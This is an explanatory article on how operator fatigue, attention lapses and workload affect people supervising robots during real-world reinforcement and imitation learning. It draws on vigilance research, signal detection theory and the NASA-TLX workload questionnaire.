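# Operator fatigue, attention lapses and workload in long robot supervision sessions

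## What an operator does while a robot learns

Many robots that learn on real hardware do so while a person, the operator, watches. The robot attempts a task repeatedly, and the operator can take control whenever an attempt goes wrong. This protects the robot and whatever it is handling, and the operator's motions while in control become examples for the robot to learn from. Training often runs for an hour or more, so safety and part of the training data depend on how alert, tired or overloaded the operator is late in the session.

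Engineers tend to take the problem for granted. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu et al. (2026) give cognitive fatigue as one reason why methods that need constant human vigilance cannot train for long. They assume this as part of their case for removing the human and do not present it as a finding. In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025) complain that learning algorithms often treat the human teacher as a static, reliable source of information, although real teachers tire, get frustrated and change how they teach.

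### One session, start to finish

The robot is learning a policy, a controller that turns camera images and joint readings into the next motor command. Nowadays this is usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. Each attempt earns a score called a reward, which might be 1 if the robot grips an object firmly and 0 if it doesn't. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that on a real robot, someone or something has to judge each attempt and reset the scene afterwards.

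*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system built at the University of California, Berkeley, that taught robot arms tasks such as pushing a memory card into a computer motherboard. The operator first drives the arm by hand to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. These examples train a classifier that will supply the reward. The operator then gives 20 to 30 full demonstrations. The operator's main work begins after that, when the robot starts practicing on its own.

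The operator sits with one hand on a SpaceMouse, a knob that senses pushes and twists in all directions, while the arm approaches the slot. If the card tilts in the gripper, or the arm gets stuck repeating a useless motion, the operator pushes the knob and the human command replaces the policy's. That moment is the takeover. The actions that follow are the correction, and the whole period from takeover until the operator hands control back is an intervention. One attempt can contain several interventions. When the attempt ends, the classifier scores it, and either a scripted motion or the operator resets the scene.

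Most of the HIL-SERL tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, though threading a timing belt took six. Individual attempts are short. The trained policy seats a memory card in 4.8 seconds, for example. If an attempt and its reset took ten seconds each, an operator would go through 270 rounds of watching and deciding in ninety minutes. The relevant unit for fatigue is the session, one continuous stretch of supervision from sitting down to the next real break, because operators can take breaks during training. Time on task is the time elapsed within a session. Training times still indicate roughly how much supervision is involved, and they have not fallen drastically since HIL-SERL. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that online methods need at least 60 minutes to produce a workable result.

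The operator is also supposed to make specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore, because Luo and colleagues found that the policy improves faster this way. They warn against repeated long interventions that steer the robot all the way to success, which inflate its estimates of future reward and can destabilize training, especially early on. So the operator has to decide every few seconds whether a wobble is a mistake the robot can learn from or the start of a wasted attempt.

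Control stations also differ in what the operator must physically do to take over. Some require the operator to hold down a button or press a pedal first. In *PAKT* (2026), the operator holds down a button to pause the policy, then makes corrections with a SpaceMouse or by pushing the arm by hand. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), the operator moves a leader arm, and a follower arm at the workplace copies it. While the policy controls the robot, both arms make the same motions, so the operator can start correcting without first moving the leader arm into position.

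### How an intervention becomes training data

The practice goes back to HG-DAgger, which Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) introduced and tested on driving. An older method, DAgger, made a weighted random choice at each time step between sending the vehicle the human's command and sending the policy's. People steer badly this way because the car responds to them only some of the time and the controls seem to lag. In HG-DAgger, the policy drives until the human judges that the car has left the set of safe states. The human then has exclusive control until the car is safe again, and only the human's actions during that recovery enter the training set, as targets for the policy to imitate. This is human-gated control, as opposed to robot-gated control, in which the machine decides when to request help.

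HG-DAgger relies on the operator to decide when to take over from the robot, and Kelly and colleagues say in a footnote that it does not suit domains where the expert cannot quickly spot and react to danger. The operator's takeovers also set the threshold for judging when the finished policy is unreliable. HG-DAgger trains several networks at once, logs how much they disagree at each takeover, and averages the last quarter of those readings. Kelly and colleagues use the late takeovers because the policy is closest to its final form by then. If the training rounds run back to back, the operator has also been working longest when those takeovers happen.

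Sirius, which Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) describe in *Robot Learning on the Job*, also learns by imitation but sorts its data into finer classes: demonstrations, ordinary robot actions, interventions, and the robot actions just before each takeover. It treats the actions before a takeover as bad data, on the assumption that the human took over because something was going wrong. Sirius weights each class by its desired share of the training data divided by its actual share. Interventions should make up half, so if they are a tenth of the stored data, each intervention step counts five times. The actions before a takeover have a desired share of zero, so they are excluded from training.

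Liu and colleagues set the window's length at 15 robot actions because they observed that their operator took about two seconds to react, or roughly 15 actions. Each task had a single operator, so the window reflects one person's average reaction time, and it stays the same however long that person has been supervising.

HIL-SERL replaced imitation with reinforcement learning. It keeps two stores of experience, one that starts with the demonstrations and one for practice, and draws half of every training batch from each. The robot's own actions go only into the practice store, while corrections go into both. Corrections are therefore sampled disproportionately often, especially early in training, when the demonstration store is still small. In principle, reinforcement learning can discover that a correction didn't help, because the reward still scores the outcome, but clumsy corrections are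 oversampled along with the good ones.

How much to trust the operator's corrections is unsettled. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trains its policies with an extra input that marks each action as better or worse than usual. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) compute that mark for the robot's own actions but set it to "better" for every human correction. They call this reasonable if experts always correct well, but concede that even expert operators cannot guarantee consistent quality and that taking over is disruptive.

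### What the systems of 2026 still ask for

Although the learning algorithms have advanced a good deal since HG-DAgger, the operator's chores have changed less. In *HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026), the operator watches the robot, corrects it with a SpaceMouse and triggers an emergency reset if it reaches a dangerous or hopeless state. The operator also labels each attempt as a success or a failure, because the camera image does not always show whether a plug is fully in its socket. In *Training in Deployment* (2026), the operator takes over through a virtual-reality controller and confirms by hand that each task is complete. According to *Mulligan* (2026), the operator usually places the objects for every episode, and the paper counts that time as a burden even when the robot succeeds.

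Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *UniIntervene++* that current practice requires a skilled operator to monitor training continuously. Their system automates most interventions but keeps human takeover as a safety fallback, so someone may still have to be present with less to do.

### Four things that can change, and workload

"Operator fatigue" may mean any of several problems, which develop at different speeds and impair different parts of the job.

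An operator's attention can lapse within seconds. During a lapse, the operator briefly does not process what is in view, even while looking at the robot. This can happen in the fifth minute as easily as in the ninetieth. Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for a decline in detection or a slowing of responses as time on a monitoring task increases, whatever the cause.

Mental fatigue is tiredness and loss of performance caused by prolonged mental work, and it builds up over the session. Sleepiness is the pressure to fall asleep. It depends mostly on the hour and on how long the person has been awake, so an operator on a night shift can be sleepy from the first attempt. A break can relieve mental fatigue but do little for an operator who slept four hours. Muscle fatigue affects the hand on the knob or the arms that move a leader arm. It may make every correction shakier while having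 little effect on the operator's ability to notice problems.

Workload is the strain that meeting a task's demands puts on a person. It differs from mental fatigue because it can be high in the first minute, when the robot fails constantly and the operator is fresh, and can fall as the robot improves while fatigue keeps rising. Robotics papers often use the word more loosely. The Sirius study reports "human workload" as the percentage of data that came from interventions, which is an intervention rate, the share of robot time steps under human control. Liu and colleagues themselves call the measure simplistic and note that their system still needs a human to monitor the robot constantly. An operator who controls the robot for 5% of a session watches it for the other 95%, and the intervention rate doesn't count the strain of watching.

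### How the job differs from a classic watch

Most of what psychologists know about long monitoring comes from tasks modeled on the radar watch, in which an observer watches a display for a rare, well-defined signal and reports it. Supervising a learning robot is similar in some ways, but three differences limit how well the findings apply to it.

First, the operator keeps switching between watching and acting, in proportions that vary widely. When Lin and colleagues ran HIL-SERL on five tasks, the human intervention rate averaged 54%, from 39% for moving a ring to 77% for folding a towel. An operator who controls the robot for three quarters of a session spends little time just watching, while a robot that has nearly mastered its task may need no intervention for many minutes. Intervening might break the monotony, but at each takeover the operator has to continue a motion that the robot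 started. *ROVE* (2026) cites work on dexterous robot hands in which a mismatch at takeover caused abrupt jumps and worse behavior after the intervention.

Signs of trouble also tend to be gradual. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied what came before takeovers by having eight people supervise a simulated arm on three tasks, for 24 runs in all. They trained a reference policy for each task, which gave an estimate, V, of how promising any situation was. Unlike at other times, V had leveled off or dropped over the steps before an intervention, as if people were reacting to a lack of progress. The robot's latest action was about as good, relative to the best available one, whether or not the person was intervening.

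Their model therefore has the operator intervene with probability α if progress over the last k steps, V(t) − V(t − k), is below a threshold δ, and with probability β otherwise. When Teegavarapu and colleagues used it to simulate operators, six learning algorithms ranked in the same order as they did with real users. The parameters are constants, so the simulated operator never tires. A real operator might, and this could appear as a lower α, meaning that more stalls go unanswered, or a lower δ, meaning that the operator is more patient with a failing robot.

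The robot's behavior changes during the session. HIL-SERL sends updated policies to the arm periodically during training, and *Training in Deployment* does so between episodes. Unlike a radar display, the robot learns from the operator's corrections, and it usually needs fewer interventions as the session goes on. What the operator learned in the first half hour about where the robot fails may be wrong by the second. This seriously complicates the study of fatigue, because time on task and the robot's skill rise together. A late drop in takeovers could reflect a better robot or an operator who has stopped noticing its failures.

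### Takeover delay and correction quality

Takeover delay, the time from the first visible sign of trouble to the takeover, is one of two outcomes that connect the operator's condition to the robot's training. The window for a takeover can be narrow. In the protocol of *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), a single trained operator steps in when failure is imminent but still recoverable, for example when the gripper starts to release while it is out of line with the plate. A stall has no such obvious starting point, so any measurement of delay needs a rule for when the trouble began. Delay is also not always a sign of inattention, because an operator who follows the HIL-SERL advice will sometimes wait on purpose.

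Correction quality is how well the operator's actions serve the task once the human has control. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored it by comparing the estimated value of the human's action with that of the reference policy's action in the same situation. They found corrections worse than both the reference policy and ordinary demonstrations by the same kind of human. The operators' actions also scored no better than those of the policy the robot finally learned, which they attributed largely to different solutions, such as grasping from the left instead of the right. A low score late in a session could therefore reflect fatigue or just another way of doing the task. Correction quality can also differ from takeover speed, since an operator can take over promptly and then fumble, or react two seconds late and correct cleanly.

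## Laboratory experiments on long watches and the theories they test

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for German submarines. They were highly trained and had strong reasons to pay attention, yet they missed more submarines the longer they watched. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the aim was to find the best length for a shift.

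Mackworth built a laboratory device to simulate watching a radar screen. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, like the second hand of a clock, and responded whenever it jumped two steps at once. According to io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, there were about 12 double jumps per half hour, and a watch usually lasted two hours. If the pointer moved once a second, about one movement in 150 was a signal.

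Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter on tank crews. Later experiments with many other tasks confirmed the pattern. In most of them, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

People also respond more slowly during a long watch. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe an early experiment in which participants watched a Mackworth clock and also pressed buttons when lights flashed. Over time, they missed more double jumps and took longer to answer the lights. They detected the most double jumps, with the fewest false reports, when they answered the lights quickly. Response time is the laboratory measure closest to takeover delay, so this suggests that slower takeovers and missed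 failures may go together.

### Seeing less or reporting less

An observer may miss more signals because they see them less well or because they have become less willing to report doubtful ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began to apply to long watches in the early 1960s, separates these possibilities by using both the hit rate (the share of signals that the observer reports) and the false-alarm rate (the share of non-signals that the observer reports by mistake).

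The theory assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence. Signals give more on average than non-signals, but both vary, so their distributions overlap. In the standard version these are two bell curves of equal width. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a cutoff. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves in standard deviations. Response bias, c, is the distance of the cutoff from the midpoint between them. A c of zero is neutral, and a positive c means that the observer wants more evidence before responding. If z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, then:

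d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Suppose that early in a session an operator takes over in 90% of the attempts that are going wrong and in 5% of those that are going fine. Since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64, d′ is 2.93 and c is 0.18. An hour later, the operator takes over in 75% of the bad attempts and 3% of the good ones, so d′ is 2.56 and c is 0.60.

Both d′ and c changed, but most of the lost hits come from greater caution, the rise in c. If c had risen to 0.60 while d′ stayed at 2.93, hits would have fallen to about 81%. If only d′ had dropped and c had stayed at 0.18, they would have fallen to about 86%.

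Greater caution about reporting signals can have causes other than fatigue. Klein and Feltmate discuss an analysis of 30 published experiments which found that participants start a watch expecting too many signals, then adjust their responses to the true rate, so hits and false alarms both fall. A learning robot's failures become rarer during a session, so an operator who demands more evidence before taking over may be adjusting sensibly.

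### Which watches cause a decline

Two teams applied the theory to long watches in 1963 and reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became more cautious but stayed just as sensitive. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell, even when participants had to choose between alternatives, so that caution could not affect the result. Klein and Feltmate point out that participants in Mackworth and Taylor's study responded every five seconds, while those in Broadbent and Gregory's responded about once a minute or less often.

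In 1977 Parasuraman and Davies proposed a taxonomy of watches to explain such conflicts. In a simultaneous task, everything the observer needs is on display, as when the observer judges whether two lines have the same length. In a successive task, the observer compares what is on display with a standard held in memory, as when the observer judges whether both lines are a little longer than usual. The taxonomy also classifies tasks by event rate, which is how often something appears that the observer must judge, whether or not it is a signal. Parasuraman concluded from the existing experiments that sensitivity fell only in successive tasks with a high event rate, at least one event every 2.5 seconds, though it didn't always fall even then.

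Parasuraman then tested this with sounds played at 15 or 30 a minute over three 15-minute blocks. In the simultaneous task, each event was a burst of noise, and the signal was a tone in the noise. In the successive task, each event was a tone, and the signal was a slightly louder one. Hits and false alarms fell in both tasks at both rates, so people became more cautious about reporting signals. Sensitivity fell only in the successive task at the faster rate.

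A much larger dataset later weakened the rule. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions. For each condition they divided the drop in sensitivity from the first to the last period of the watch by the square root of the mean square error, a measure of unexplained variation. The average effect was 0.71, and the great majority of conditions showed some loss. They also separated sensory tasks, such as judging brightness, from cognitive tasks that use letters or digits.

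| Kind of task | Loss of sensitivity with slow events | Loss of sensitivity with fast events |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, sensory | 0.91 (7 conditions) | 0.74 (30 conditions) |
| Simultaneous, cognitive | 0.00 (1 condition) | 0.47 (30 conditions) |
| Successive, sensory | 0.38 (15 conditions) | 0.72 (45 conditions) |
| Successive, cognitive | 0.78 (3 conditions) | 0.76 (5 conditions) |

The biggest loss was in slow, simultaneous, sensory tasks, though only seven conditions support that figure. Under Parasuraman's rule, only successive tasks with fast events would show a loss. In a regression, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest for successive sensory tasks, and to about 0.5 for simultaneous cognitive tasks. For successive cognitive and simultaneous sensory tasks, faster events went with slightly smaller losses.

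Robot supervision is hard to place in this table. The task is successive, because the operator compares the arm's motion with a remembered idea of a good attempt. If each ten-second attempt is one event, the rate is six a minute, well below Parasuraman's threshold of 24, but it could be above the threshold if every hesitation of the gripper counts as an event.

How long the signal lasts may matter more. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections can decline when signals are brief but don't when the signal stays in view. A jammed arm stays jammed until someone intervenes, so a tired operator will probably notice it eventually but take over later. A card that slips out of the gripper in half a second is a brief signal, much more like Mackworth's double jump.

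### Newer experiments on memory, deadlines and multitasking

Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, suspected that people appear to do worse on successive tasks partly because those tasks take longer to answer. Experimenters often count late answers as misses, which lowers scores on the slower task.

Gartenberg and colleagues analyzed data from 57 students who each spent 40 minutes judging pairs of letters in 1,200 two-second trials, 40 of which were signals. The letters were small and far apart, so participants had to move their eyes from one to the other. One group had to remember a target pair, a red "p" with a blue "d", and look for it. The other group looked for any pair that differed in letter or color. In a training run, the researchers adjusted how long the letters stayed on screen for each person so that everyone started at a similar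 level.

Accuracy on signals fell by the same amount in both groups over the 40 minutes. When Gartenberg and colleagues counted answers slower than 1.5 seconds as misses, the memory group did worse overall, but its accuracy still fell no faster than the other group's. Some effect sizes in the paper exceed 1, which is impossible for a share of variance. Recalculated from the F statistics, the share of variance associated with time on task after setting aside other factors (partial eta squared) is about 0.20 for the decline in accuracy and 0.43 for the slowing of responses.

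Eye tracking showed that participants became slower to find the first letter, to move to the second and to respond after seeing it, with recalculated effects of 0.14, 0.13 and 0.34. Responding slowed the most. Participants also became less likely to look at both letters. Gartenberg and colleagues explain this with microlapses, interruptions of thought that last tens of milliseconds. A few microlapses only delay the answer, but a run of them can use up all the time available.

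Late in a session, an operator might therefore look straight at a tilting part and still be slow to act. The effect of the delay depends on the robot's task. Another half second makes almost no difference when the arm is stuck against a ledge, but it ruins the attempt when the gripper is about to let go of a plate.

Curley, Rhodes and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, also varied memory load. Thirty adults aged 18 to 26 compared pairs of lines in two two-hour sessions, one with a memory requirement and one without. Average response time rose from 614 milliseconds in the first quarter of the trials to 659 in the second, then stayed about level. Accuracy fell from 91% to 89%, a marginally significant change. Memory load did not reliably affect either measure. In the task without memory load, false alarms rose from 2.6% to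 3.6% between the first two quarters, so these participants were not simply becoming more cautious.

Operators have to steer as well as watch, but most vigilance tasks don't include steering. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, had students follow a moving target with a steering wheel while pressing a pedal for every letter that appeared except "X". They tested 123 students across two experiments. In the first, which had usable data from 56 students, the combined task lasted about 12 minutes. Students responded to just over 98% of the target letters throughout, but their responses became steadily slower. When the gap between letters was one or four seconds, they also became better at not pressing for an "X" and then worse again, but this did not happen when the gap was two seconds.

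This task is very different from waiting for a rare failure, because four letters in five required a response. The students had also done the letter task alone for another 12 minutes beforehand, so the experiment can't separate the effect of adding the steering from practice and tiredness. Still, responses slowed, as in the other two experiments, though this time hits did not drop. Someone who counts only missed failures could overlook the early part of a decline.

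### Sensitivity, bias or lapses

Psychologists have argued for sixty years about what declines during a long watch, partly because of problems with the measurements. Skinner and Giesbrecht's *Beyond detection rate* (2025) points out that the hit rate can't separate sensitivity from bias, and that common vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms to estimate either reliably.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek used this to challenge the whole idea that sensitivity falls. If observers become more cautious, hits and false alarms should both decrease. But in a short, easy task, observers already make almost no false alarms, so only hits can decrease, and the formula for d′ then gives a lower sensitivity even if only their caution has changed.

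They tested the argument by asking people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. For the other group, some were lures, which named animals without four legs and were as common as targets. Sensitivity appeared to fall in both groups when it was calculated from all the words. It didn't fall when it was calculated from targets and lures alone, where people did make false alarms, and only the shift toward caution remained.

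In reply, Fraulini and colleagues objected to the theory, method and procedure. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature, and also note that the original paper's title restricts its claim to "modern" vigilance tasks, which are often short. Older experiments with many false alarms, or with a forced choice between alternatives, don't have the same problem.

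Attention lapses can also distort d′ and c. Suppose the operator in the worked example has unchanged perception and caution, but is not paying attention on one attempt in six. Hits fall from 90% to 75%, as before, and false alarms fall from 5% to about 4.2%. The formulas then give a d′ of 2.41 and a c of 0.53. The operator appears less sensitive and more cautious, although neither perception nor caution has changed.

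To separate the three causes, experimenters need signals of different strengths. They can then plot how often people respond at each strength and fit a curve, commonly of this form:

P(response) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)Φ((x − m)/s)

Here x is the strength of the signal and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The signal strength at which Φ reaches one half is m, which rises as people become more cautious about responding. A larger s makes the curve shallower, which means lower sensitivity. The guess rate γ is how often people respond when there is no signal, and the lapse rate λ is how often they miss even a very strong one.

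McCarley and Yamani fitted curves of this kind to responses from early and late in a watch and found all three changes: lower sensitivity, more caution and more lapses. Román-Caballero and colleagues then applied the method to a large existing dataset in which the usual measures had shown a loss of sensitivity. They found an increase in lapses instead. McCarley and colleagues have since reported something similar. The title of their 2026 paper, cited by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) in *Advances in vigilance research*, lists changes in bias, lapse rate and guess rate, but not sensitivity.

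New experiments still find that d′ falls. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports a large fall over 18 minutes in participants who received no feedback; the average change was 1.09 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. But when d′ is calculated from hits and false alarms, lapses could also explain the fall. Gartenberg and colleagues used a different index of sensitivity, A′, which fell slightly in both groups while caution roughly doubled on their scale. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which a shift in bias alone produces that kind of fall in A′.

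The newer evidence favors caution and lapses of attention as the usual causes of declining detection. Klein and Feltmate think real losses of sensitivity shouldn't be ruled out for every task, and fast, difficult tasks are the most likely exceptions. Anyone recording robot sessions could use part of the method by grading failures by how obvious they are. An operator who doesn't respond to a dropped part has probably had a lapse of attention, while one who doesn't respond to subtle misalignments may be cautious or may not see them.

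### Resource depletion

The most widely held explanation of the decline is that attention draws on a limited supply, which a continuous watch uses up faster than the observer can replenish it. The best support for this is that harder watches tend to produce steeper declines. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, cite several experiments with this result and add that lack of sleep makes the decline worse. Watching is also stressful. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a three-hour experiment in which people who only watched for brighter lights had raised stress hormones, as did people who operated buttons, levers and pedals.

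The theory is hardest to reconcile with results from some of the most demanding watches. In the 1960s, Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal at any moment. If attention drains with use, it should have drained fastest on these tasks. People missed many signals, but their performance declined little or not at all over several hours. Jerison found nearly the opposite with three displays, where performance began to decline from the first signals, so a task's complexity doesn't predict the decline in any simple way.

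Nobody has established what the supply consists of, either. One proposal is glucose, with a reserve of glycogen in the brain's support cells. Hemmerich and colleagues say this still needs much more testing, and that some experiments found no effect of low blood sugar on sustained attention.

Depletion theory implies that when an operator alternates between watching a robot and correcting it, each correction depletes the operator further. A robot that needs constant help should therefore tire the operator sooner, and the operator should monitor worst just after a run of difficult corrections. Gluckman found a similar effect in 1990. People who switched from two monitoring tasks to one partway through a watch did worse immediately afterward than people who had done the single task throughout.

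### Underload and mind wandering

According to underload theories, watching is too dull to hold people's attention, so they begin to respond automatically or think about something else. The direct evidence comes from people's own reports. Lupiáñez and colleagues describe work by Schwartzman and colleagues in which unrelated thoughts became more frequent as performance fell, even over short periods. Other experimenters found that people did better when the task was more varied or engaging, and in one experiment they did worse on an easy task alone than when they also had a second task.

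Boredom doesn't explain why performance also declines faster in many demanding tasks. Reports of mind wandering can't establish whether the wandering or the tiredness came first, since people's minds may wander because they are already tired. Klein and Feltmate also describe a study in which jumping spiders showed a decline strikingly like the human one, which is somewhat hard to explain with a theory that depends on daydreaming. In another study they describe, caffeine reduced the decline.

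If monotony causes attention lapses, taking the controls to correct the robot should make the operator more alert. Alertness should be highest just after an intervention and lowest after a long stretch in which the robot has done well. Depletion theory predicts the reverse, at least after hard corrections. Researchers could test these predictions by comparing takeover delays soon after an intervention with delays after ten minutes without one, using failures of similar difficulty.

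Some psychologists combine the two ideas and expect the best performance at moderate load. Hemmerich and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's performance declined at low and high load but not in between, though later studies didn't always reproduce this result. If the pattern holds for robot supervision, the operator should do best midway through the robot's training, when the arm still fails regularly but no longer needs help in most attempts.

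A change of pace may itself affect detection. In a 1975 experiment, people who switched abruptly from a slow to a fast stream of events detected fewer signals than people who had watched the fast stream throughout. People who switched from fast to slow did better than those who had watched only the slow stream. Gluckman changed the number of tasks rather than their speed, and found what looks like the opposite. An operator's job changes in both ways at each takeover, so it is hard to know which result applies.

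### Resource control

Thomson, Besner and Smilek also proposed a theory that combines ideas from both sides. In this theory, the amount of attention stays constant, but the mind tends to wander unless executive control prevents it. Executive control is the ability to keep a goal in mind and suppress distractions. It weakens with time on task, so more of the attention goes to unrelated thoughts.

In *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022) tested the central claim with data from 617 people. For 33 minutes, participants reported which way the middle arrow pointed while ignoring the arrows around it. The rare signal was a middle arrow that was out of line, which required pressing a different key. The researchers measured executive control by how much performance dropped when the surrounding arrows pointed the other way.

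Control and hits both declined, as the theory requires. People whose control declined also lost more hits than those whose control held up. But the relationship was tiny. The correlation between the two trends was −0.14, so one explained only about 2% of the variance in the other. The measure of change in control was also unreliable, which could have hidden a stronger link.

People whose control didn't decline at all still had fewer hits over time, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. In a simple reaction-time task mixed in with the arrows, they also slowed down more than people whose control had weakened, though the difference wasn't significant. Luna and colleagues concluded that something besides executive control must contribute.

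For robot supervision, the theory suggests that watching will deteriorate before correcting does. Operators have to pay attention while they are moving the arm, but their minds can wander while the robot is doing well. They would then take over late, though their corrections might still be adequate. Weak control could also affect when an intervention ends, because HIL-SERL operators are supposed to make a short correction and let go, which means resisting the urge to finish the task themselves. If interventions on the same kind of failure grew longer late in a session, that would fit this explanation.

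### Motivation and opportunity cost

Perhaps people remain able to keep watching but gradually stop finding it worthwhile. In the opportunity-cost model, the brain compares the value of the current task with the value of other things it could be doing, though the person may not be aware of this. The feeling of effort reflects the alternatives the person is giving up. As a dull watch continues, those alternatives become more attractive relative to watching.

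The theory's strongest evidence is that performance can recover without rest. Luna and colleagues cite a study in which an unexpected cash reward after an hour reversed part of the decline, which shouldn't have happened if the observers had simply run out of attention. Lupiáñez and colleagues cite newer experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind wandering and the decline in performance.

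But the recovery was partial, and wanting to do well is often not enough. Urging participants to be especially attentive made no difference in Mackworth's experiment. The radar crews had good reason to look for submarines and still missed them. Supporters could answer that watching an empty screen for another minute can lose its value even when finding a submarine remains valuable. But unless the theory can measure the value of watching in advance, it can explain any result.

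Curley and colleagues use a theory that combines motivation and fatigue. In this theory, people notice when their performance drops below a personal standard, then either try harder or accept the lower standard for comfort. Microlapses are short escapes from the effort. The theory allows for recoveries within a session as well as a gradual decline.

An operator's behavior should then depend on the consequences of a failure. If a missed failure means a broken camera, the operator will keep watching closely. If it means another automatic reset and ten lost seconds, the operator may not bother to intervene, particularly when taking over is awkward. Corrections could get worse for the same reason, as the operator settles for getting the part into the slot somehow. The operator's standards would have dropped more than their ability, so raising the stakes late in the session should reverse at least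 some of the decline.

### From forty minutes at a screen to hours with a robot

Unlike robot sessions, laboratory tasks keep the signals equally difficult and frequent as the observer tires. If performance declines, the experimenter can therefore be fairly confident that time on task is responsible. This makes it reasonable to expect some decline in operators too, but its size is harder to predict.

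Hancock has argued that psychologists largely create the decline by making people watch something they don't want to watch. Hemmerich and colleagues take this seriously and cite a study of mammogram readers, who have far more at stake than students do and whose sensitivity did not fall. But they also point to declines in automated driving and military surveillance. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty became slower to spot pop-up targets. The experimenters recommended limiting such duty to an hour or less.

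Most of the newer experiments here last between 12 and 40 minutes, which is long enough to show the early decline, but they provide little evidence about the second hour of a robot session. A 1989 study by Warm and colleagues comes closest to a working day. Participants worked three consecutive 12-hour days, each with four one-hour watches separated by data entry. They became more drowsy, strained and tired over each day and over the three days, especially when the watch required memory and the data entry was heavy. Switching tasks every hour therefore did not keep them fresh, though a robot operator may switch several times a minute.

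Student participants are also beginners at the task. Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until detection became automatic, and then found no decline. An experienced operator might recognize a bad grasp just as automatically, but automatic detection depends on the signal staying the same, and a robot fails in new ways as it learns.

Hemmerich and colleagues note that the familiar curve, steep at first and then flatter, describes group averages and rarely fits individuals. A laboratory therefore can't use it to decide that a particular operator should stop after 30 minutes.

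These experiments differ most from robot supervision in how people make corrections. In nearly all of them, people respond by pressing a key, which they can do late or at the wrong moment but can hardly do clumsily. A robot operator has to guide a part into a slot, and the robot learns from every motion. Rann and Almor's steering task is closer to this work, but its target never jams or falls, and no system learns from the student's mistakes.

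## How workload and fatigue are measured: NASA-TLX and other instruments

In a laboratory vigilance test, the experimenter decides when each signal appears and can score every response. Researchers can't schedule a learning robot's failures, so they usually ask operators how they are coping. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland introduced in 1988 in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*. They treated workload as a burden on the person rather than a property of the task, so two operators can supervise the same robot equally well at very different workloads.

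### Six ratings and fifteen choices

After a task, the person rates six aspects of it by marking a 12-centimeter line for each. The researcher converts the marks to numbers up to 100. Five of the lines run from low to high, but the line for performance runs from good to poor, so a high number there means the person felt unsuccessful.

The person also compares the scales in pairs. Six scales make 15 pairs, and in each pair the person picks the scale that contributed more to the workload of that task. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5, and the six weights add up to 15. The two common scores are:

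weighted score = sum of (rating × weight) / 15

raw score = sum of ratings / 6

Suppose an operator gives these answers after ninety minutes with a robot arm:

| Scale | What the operator rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, looking, searching | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning, controlling | 20 | 0 | 0 |
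| Temporal demand | Time pressure from the pace of the task | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Performance | Success in meeting the task's goals | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard the operator had to work, mentally and physically | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | Stress, irritation and discouragement | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Total | | 270 | 15 | 820 |

The weighted score is 820/15, or 54.7, and the raw score is 270/6, or 45. The weighted score is almost ten points higher because weighting counts the high mental rating five times and omits the low physical rating.

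Hart and Staveland tested the questionnaire on six men who did 13 laboratory tasks, including arithmetic and tracking a moving target. The six ratings accounted for 86% of the variation in a separate rating of overall workload. In another study, ratings of the same tasks four weeks apart correlated at 0.83. According to NASA's manual, the combined score varies much less from person to person than a single workload rating does. So people use the scales consistently, but it is harder to establish that their ratings are right because, as Hart and Staveland point out, there is no objective measure of workload to check them against.

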